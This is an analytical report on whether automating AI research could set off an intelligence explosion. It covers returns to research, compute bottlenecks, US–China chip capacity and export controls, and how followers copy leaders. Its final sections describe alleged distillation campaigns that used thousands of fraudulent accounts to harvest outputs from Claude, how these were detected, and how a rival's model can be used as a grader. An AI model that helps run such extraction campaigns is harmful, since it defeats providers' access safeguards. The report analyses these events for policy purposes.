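Two of their assumptions give a rough value for λ. They define full automation as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, but their median guess is that software progress would be only eight times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and experiments need compute. This implies that λ is about 0.3, since 900 to the power of 0.3 is roughly 8. The table is calculated with that value, a first doubling that takes a month, and no ceiling.

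| λ/β | Growth exponent p | First 10 doublings | First 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 5 years | 60,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 13 months | 11 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 9 months | 22 months |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | 6 months | 7 months |

Over forty doublings, a trillionfold gain, a developer with a ratio of 0.8 slows down over a decade, while one with a ratio of 1.2 finishes in under two years. But over the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, their times differ by only about four months. A developer could therefore go through a year of extremely rapid software progress without finding out whether its ratio was above or below 1.

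Software may not have room for forty doublings. Davidson and Houlden guess that after full automation it could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) before reaching a ceiling, and they lower the ratio as software approaches that ceiling. Their simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that one year would bring more than three years of AI progress, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would bring more than ten.

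For two rivals, the size of the ratio matters more than whether it exceeds 1. At one doubling a month and a ratio of 1.2, diffusion must halve the gap within about 20 months to keep a small lead from growing. At a ratio of 3.6, it must do so in under 5 months. Davidson and Houlden's median therefore implies that parity is unstable, but that moderate copying could maintain it for some time.

### People and compute grew together

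Even with better statistics, historical ratios cannot easily show whether AI progress came mostly from people or from experiments on more chips, because both inputs grew at nearly the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

Full automation would multiply research labour while compute stayed nearly fixed, so the forecast depends on how much each contributes to progress, which can't be read from the record. If both inputs triple each year and efficiency triples too, the return to all research effort is 1. If labour accounts for two-thirds of that effort, the return to labour alone is 0.67, and if it accounts for one-third, the return is 0.33. In the second case, the return to all effort would have to exceed 3 before automated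 labour could sustain an acceleration by itself. One-third is plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and in standard economics a developer that spends its money well spends on each input in proportion to its importance.

Eth and Davidson count only people, so they may credit researchers with progress that came from growing compute. They reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips would support more and more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the paper's findings as inconclusive.

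Growth in compute also distorts the measure of algorithmic progress. Researchers usually measure gains in algorithmic efficiency as the gains in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. However, some algorithms help only in very large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute times either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a world, a researcher looking back on years of growing compute would see steady algorithmic progress and wrongly expect it to continue on fixed hardware.

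### How much AI speeds up research now

Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from pasting snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on that account, reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Both figures measure the volume of code. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines may be producing longer programs, or doing work that nobody would have bothered with before.

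Estimates of productivity are lower. Anthropic's staff put their own gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People can misjudge such gains badly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential trial of early-2025 tools in which AI made software developers less productive.

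There is less evidence on research itself. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The models released in 2025 did better half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration.

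In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) claims to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The company's researchers certainly use AI heavily. A chart from its September report, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces, puts the median researcher's spending on coding agents at about $600 a day in late August, up from almost nothing in February. That would be $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Willison's best guess is that the steep rise since late July came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI is reporting on itself, and spending is a more direct measure of how much researchers value AI than of how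 much it speeds them up.

AI can greatly speed up some research tasks while speeding up research as a whole much less. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people still did the rest at their old speed, research would go five times as fast, and no improvement on the automated part would make it faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. The paper objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. If the objection is right, running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping, and an acceleration has to come from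 AI that can do new kinds of work.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence into a test for self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as acceleration without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
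- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The response of research effort to capability is the extra effective research that each point on the index brings. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The feedback sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

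Over a longer period the gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56. To pass, staff would have had to become roughly ten to twelve times as productive.

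The result depends heavily on the first number, the return to research. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, while others cover every method that improves a model. The table shows the calculation for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, though they did it themselves only for threefold growth.

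| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Product if staff became 4 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

With tenfold growth, the feedback would already sustain itself. That row probably overstates the case, because it combines the fastest estimate of progress with a productivity gain that staff reported about themselves. If productivity had only doubled, the product would be about 0.6 even with tenfold growth. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold lately, which would mean that the return on it was lower. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. The evidence therefore suggests that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, but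 this conclusion is not secure.

If it is right, p is below 1 for research on fixed compute, so a developer's proportional lead over a rival with equal resources would shrink even without copying. Revenue could change this, because a leader can spend the money that better AI brings in on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues' figures leave that money out.

### A one-off speed-up

A developer that automates its research gets an initial jump in speed, after which progress may or may not keep accelerating. Davidson and Houlden treat the two separately. Their initial speed-up ranges from 2- to 32-fold, but a developer could get all of it and then slow down if λ/β is below 1.

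Only continued acceleration makes parity permanently unstable. If both rivals get the same one-off speed-up and p is below 1, a small lead shrinks faster in relative terms than it did before, because everything happens faster.

The jump can still greatly widen the gap between rivals if one gets it first. Suppose both are growing at 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and automation triples the leader's rate to 4.2 six months before the follower automates. In those six months the leader gains 1.4 on the follower, which is a fourfold lead. If p = 1, the lead stops growing once the follower has automated too, but a fourfold gap takes far longer to close by copying than the 10 per cent gap that may have decided who automated first.

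A jump also happens gradually. While automation is under way, each gain in capability brings more automation, which temporarily raises the exponent p. If research speed triples while capability rises tenfold, this adds about 0.48 to p over that stretch, so a p of 0.9 becomes 1.38 before falling back. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Parity would be unstable during the spurt and stable again afterwards, but the rivals would be left with whatever gap they had reached by then.

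They describe two ways for a spurt to end. An algorithm may be close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Or AI may improve only one of two processes that a system needs. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts one to a tenth of what it used before, the total falls by 45 per cent. Cutting that process's compute to zero would only halve the total.

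### The case on each side

Sceptics of increasing returns can accept every figure on AI coding and still expect only a temporary speed-up. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common remark that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A new robot speeds up the harvest at first by picking the apples within its reach. After that, the harvest depends on the apples it cannot reach, and speeds up again only if someone builds a taller robot.

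Sceptics can also point to how much research spending the threshold would require. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' formulas, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much smarter researchers are worth compared with more of them. Existing estimates of that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up just over half of all research spending at the higher value, and more than the whole budget at the lower one. The formula somewhat overstates the share needed because it leaves out the extra copies that more efficient software can run on the same chips. The estimates behind the measure are also out of date.

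AI might also get better mainly at raising scores on AI benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help optimise algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, perhaps because the broad ones lacked data. A leader would then pull away in research that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, but would gain less in capabilities that a rival had reason to fear.

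Proponents rely mainly on the trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years therefore understates how much the next point on the index will raise productivity. A loop that measures 0.56 on average could be near 1 at the margin. In a separate note on the paper, METR (2026) lists the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration early, from data to experiments, and does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. Its researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

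Software research does not have to sustain the feedback loop alone. Davidson and colleagues simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors, such as hardware. Growth in the simulation reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough, but the apple-picking model gives reason to doubt that it would.

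### The observation that would decide

Sceptics and proponents both predict that research will speed up when AI takes over most of it. They disagree about the second and third generations of automated researchers. The feedback sustains itself if the rate of algorithmic progress keeps rising from one generation to the next while human staff and compute stay flat, but not if the rate jumps once and then levels off or declines.

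No leading developer is likely to stop buying chips to find out, so researchers need another method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which would show how much labour achieves when compute is scarce. This is expensive, though using AI labour instead of people would cut the cost. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams' work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

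Developers already hold much of the other evidence. Outsiders have no data on what share of research spending goes on running AI researchers, and only uncertain estimates of the compute used for models trained since 2024. If they had several years of these figures, they could subtract the growth in inputs from the growth in algorithmic efficiency and see whether the difference was rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into the automation of AI R&D its first policy priority. Until developers publish the figures, a rival has to infer the leader's research speed from the models the leader releases, which may come out months after the speed has changed.

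## Compute as a limit and as a barrier

AI researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. Automated researchers would have to do the same, and they would also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models only the chips that automated researchers run on, but warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress. Developers also need compute for each model's final training run and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent roughly half its compute in 2025 on research and training. Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs.

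### How far labour can replace compute

A shortage of compute can slow every developer, and it can hold back a developer with fewer chips more than its rival. How much it does either depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it reads

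F = [½ × C^(1 − 1/σ) + ½ × L^(1 − 1/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Research effort depends on compute for experiments and on research labour, which can be human or automated. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a developer that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per unit of labour, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. With a fixed stock of compute, adding labour can raise research effort without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1.

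Suppose both inputs start at 1, so that F is 1, and labour then rises tenfold:

- At σ = 0.5, F = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8.
- At σ = 2, F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)² = 2.08², or about 4.3.

A rival with the same labour and twice the compute reaches 3.3 at σ = 0.5, an advantage of about 1.8-fold. At σ = 2 it reaches 5.2, an advantage of about 1.2-fold.

| Elasticity σ | Effort after labour rises tenfold | Advantage from double compute, before the rise | Advantage from double compute, after the rise |
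|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Scarce compute slows both rivals but can preserve the lead of the one with more of it. At σ = 0.5, automation makes a compute advantage more valuable, because both sides then have plenty of labour but too little compute for experiments.

The table assumes both sides have equal labour, which is unrealistic once AI systems do the research. A developer with twice as much compute of every kind can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so F doubles at any elasticity. A high elasticity would let both sides go faster with the chips they have, but it would do little to help the side with fewer chips catch up.

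Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, it can do so as long as λ exceeds β, as in the model without a compute limit. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts estimated returns about threefold, to below 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

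Under such a ceiling, a head start in software shrinks in relative terms, as it does with a fixed human staff, but an advantage in compute lasts. If neither rival copies the other and their compute stays fixed, the ratio of their software levels settles at the ratio of their compute raised to the power λ/β. If λ/β is 1.2, a developer with twice its rival's compute ends up with software about 2.3 times as efficient as its rival's.

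### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the compute each company used per employee with the price of compute relative to wages. From 27 yearly observations, they got an elasticity of 2.58 with one version of the model and −0.10 with another. An elasticity cannot be negative, but the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

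The first version counts research compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace another. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the company's own training runs. If both grow tenfold, the company can run no more experiments at the scale of its best models than before. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments.

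The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, even though the second estimate is supposed to show how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed.

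The first estimate is also less firm than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The new figure is below 1, though too close to 1 to be distinguished from it with the available data.

### Whether experiments have to be large

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to sceptics who borrow an elasticity from other industries. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Forethought converts such figures into the most that unlimited research labour could speed up progress on today's chips. In terms of σ, and with equal weights, the ceilings are:

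| Elasticity σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.87 | 102-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold |

Forethought finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the process, whereas a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can still accept the low ceiling. Forethought's firmer objection is that the borrowed estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could raise research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight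 AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

Like Eth and Davidson, Forethought argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Such gains don't help if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. But Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips for ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

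This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but it does not show that small experiments are always enough. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, some algorithms help mainly in big training runs, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer limited to small tests might have passed it over.

Forethought thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. With a thousand times the labour, research goes 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, though Forethought argues that the choice within this range makes little difference early on. Compute can be a serious barrier to a follower even when it limits progress only mildly. At σ = 0.83, a rival with the same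 labour and double the compute would do research 1.7 times as fast, almost as large an advantage as in the σ = 0.5 example above.

### How the leading companies compare

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same arithmetic speed. Its estimates below cover all the compute that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. They draw on financial filings, analysts' figures, studies of large data centres and the companies' disclosures of electrical power.

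| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's estimated lead in compute over Google DeepMind is well within the uncertainty, and its median estimate is less than 1.5 times Anthropic's. A follower can offset a gap of that size by giving research a larger share of its chips. For example, a company with a million H100-equivalents that devotes 75 per cent to research has as much research compute as one with 1.5 million that devotes half. Followers can also rent compute, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX.

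Closing a gap this way may get harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. According to Epoch's *AI chips*, the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The five developers could outgrow the market because they used only about three-tenths of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI warns that for scaling to continue, the whole industry would have to build faster, although its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, each can grow faster than the market only if another's share shrinks. RAND's reinvestment loop, in which higher income buys more hardware, would then favour the richest bidder.

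### How the United States and China compare

The gap between the two states is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The estimate is based on customs records and Chinese production data.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead, and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This excludes smuggled chips. It also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American rules generally permit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and a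 third of China's, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used.

The smuggling estimate is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch scales this up by assuming that roughly a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It then combines the result with a second estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each sells.

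ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from use, by adding up the chips needed to serve its AI users and train its models. The minimum is about 558,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 2.8 million if only 20 per cent of the chips are working at any time.

If the American side has about seven times the compute for experiments and both sides have the tenfold labour from the earlier example, the American advantage in research effort is 4.6-fold at σ = 0.5 and twofold at σ = 2. If both sides' researchers run on chips, the advantage is sevenfold at either value. These figures treat each country as one developer, but American compute is split among competitors that repeat much of each other's work.

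### Export controls and the memory shortage

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply. It dropped that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In December the White House allowed Nvidia to sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest chip clusters relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

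Large-scale exports would change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that many would more than double China's stock. Actual volumes have been far smaller. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval. Nvidia used the spare capacity to make newer chips for American customers. When factories are full, making chips for one side can reduce the supply for the other.

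China's own production depends largely on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent within the estimates' range of uncertainty. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China stockpiled foreign memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half will use a slower kind of memory.

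Even with much more memory, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia in total computing power. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it nearly 200 times as much computing power overall. Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would grow to ninefold, because export controls also keep advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

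These comparisons use arithmetic speed, which favors Nvidia. The speed at which a chip moves data often matters more for running AI models, and by that measure the 2028 gap is about 32-fold. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

### Electricity

China has the advantage in electrical power. According to the Modern War Institute article, it has more than double America's generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast. Less efficient chips use up part of that advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025.

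China's spare electricity is of little use while it is short of chips, but should matter more once it can make enough of them. In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a commenter sees a very serious chance that China will overtake the United States in compute after 2030, if it masters advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips) while American developers run short of power. Epoch AI also expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines only after 2030. The American lead in compute may therefore last for the rest of the decade but not permanently.

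### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls push China to build the industry that will make it independent. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips run their work on Huawei's, which exposes faults in Huawei's software. As Huawei fixes these faults, its chips become more useful and more developers adopt them. Nvidia's own software improved through similar feedback from its customers.

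Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. But Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

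AI's feedback on its own development improves software and design, but China is short of memory and chip-making machines, which American export controls restrict directly. To match Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to double its production relative to Nvidia's every year for nearly five years. Beijing restricted Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed its sale, which suggests that China would be promoting its own chips even if it could buy foreign ones freely. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the controls have sped up that effort.

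## Copying by publication, imitation and distillation

A follower that is short of chips can still learn from the leader. The diffusion rate, δ, combines all the ways it can do so, including espionage and the theft of weights. The other ways are lawful or contested, and each leaves the follower different work to do.

| Channel | What the follower gets | How long it takes | What the follower must still supply |
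|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Methods and results | Months to reproduce | Data, engineering and compute |
| Open weights | A working model | Days | Chips to run it, and a way to build the next one |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what failed | Weeks to months | Compute, data and colleagues |
| Knowing that something is possible | A direction worth funding | No time at all | The method itself |
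| Training on a rival's outputs | Skill at particular tasks | Days to collect, weeks or months to use | A base model and compute for training |

The times are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the channels separately.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released GPT-1, which used it. Papers seldom include the training data, the engineering needed to run a method on thousands of chips, or the experiments that failed. Employees who change jobs know much of this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Departing employees are not allowed to take documents or code, and job moves probably spread much less knowledge between American and Chinese developers.

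Open weights give a follower all of a model's capability at once, but only up to the level of the best open-weight model. They don't show how to train its successor.

Knowing that an approach works saves the follower from testing the others. Suppose five approaches look equally promising and each takes four months to test. A developer trying them one at a time needs a year on average to find the one that works, while a rival that already knows which one works needs four months.

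### How DeepSeek reproduced o1

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI kept the training details secret and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. But it said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It also published a graph showing that accuracy rose with the compute spent on thinking. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce.

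The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 at mathematics and coding, in January 2025, about four months later. Its published method started from V3, a general language model that DeepSeek had already trained:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program scores each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution.
3. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.
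4. Over many rounds, the model learns to reason at greater length and to check its own work.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on a small set of readable worked examples.

OpenAI had in effect given DeepSeek a goal and a strong hint. DeepSeek supplied the base model, the chips and the engineers, and had published its version of reinforcement learning seven months before o1 appeared. A developer starting from nothing would therefore need longer than the four months between o1 and R1. DeepSeek was also more than four months behind, because OpenAI had the method working before announcing it. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had demonstrated o1's successor, o3.

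American officials say that R1 also learned from rivals' outputs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns from at least 2024 to extract material from American models for training V3 and R1. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

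DeepSeek's researchers had addressed part of this in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed their paper on R1. They said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its base model's training data included web pages with AI-generated text. The dispute matters for the value of δ because, if R1 came mostly from a hint and DeepSeek's own work, a leader could not have prevented it by guarding its outputs.

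### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations of distillation to the public and to Congress within two weeks of each other. In a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the letter also said Chinese developers had gone beyond extracting chains of reasoning and now combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

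In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. In June it also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives larger figures from a September report.

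| Company accused | When Anthropic reported it, or the period covered | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million |

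The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Some of the traffic may therefore have served customers as well as producing training data.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start copying a model almost as soon as it is released, so most of the delay comes from training on the collected outputs.

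Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the accusations to argue for export controls. The security agencies' agreement makes the accusations more credible, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

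### How much distillation can transfer

The volumes are too small to replace a base model's training data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded a thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), they would total about 150 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many.

Teaching a skill to an existing model takes far less data. DeepSeek gave several smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability with about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February were a modest amount, while the 13 million attributed to MiniMax were ample.

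A follower can also use a rival's model to grade answers, rather than to produce answers for its own model to imitate. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The follower's model then learns from its own attempts, and may become better than the model that grades it.

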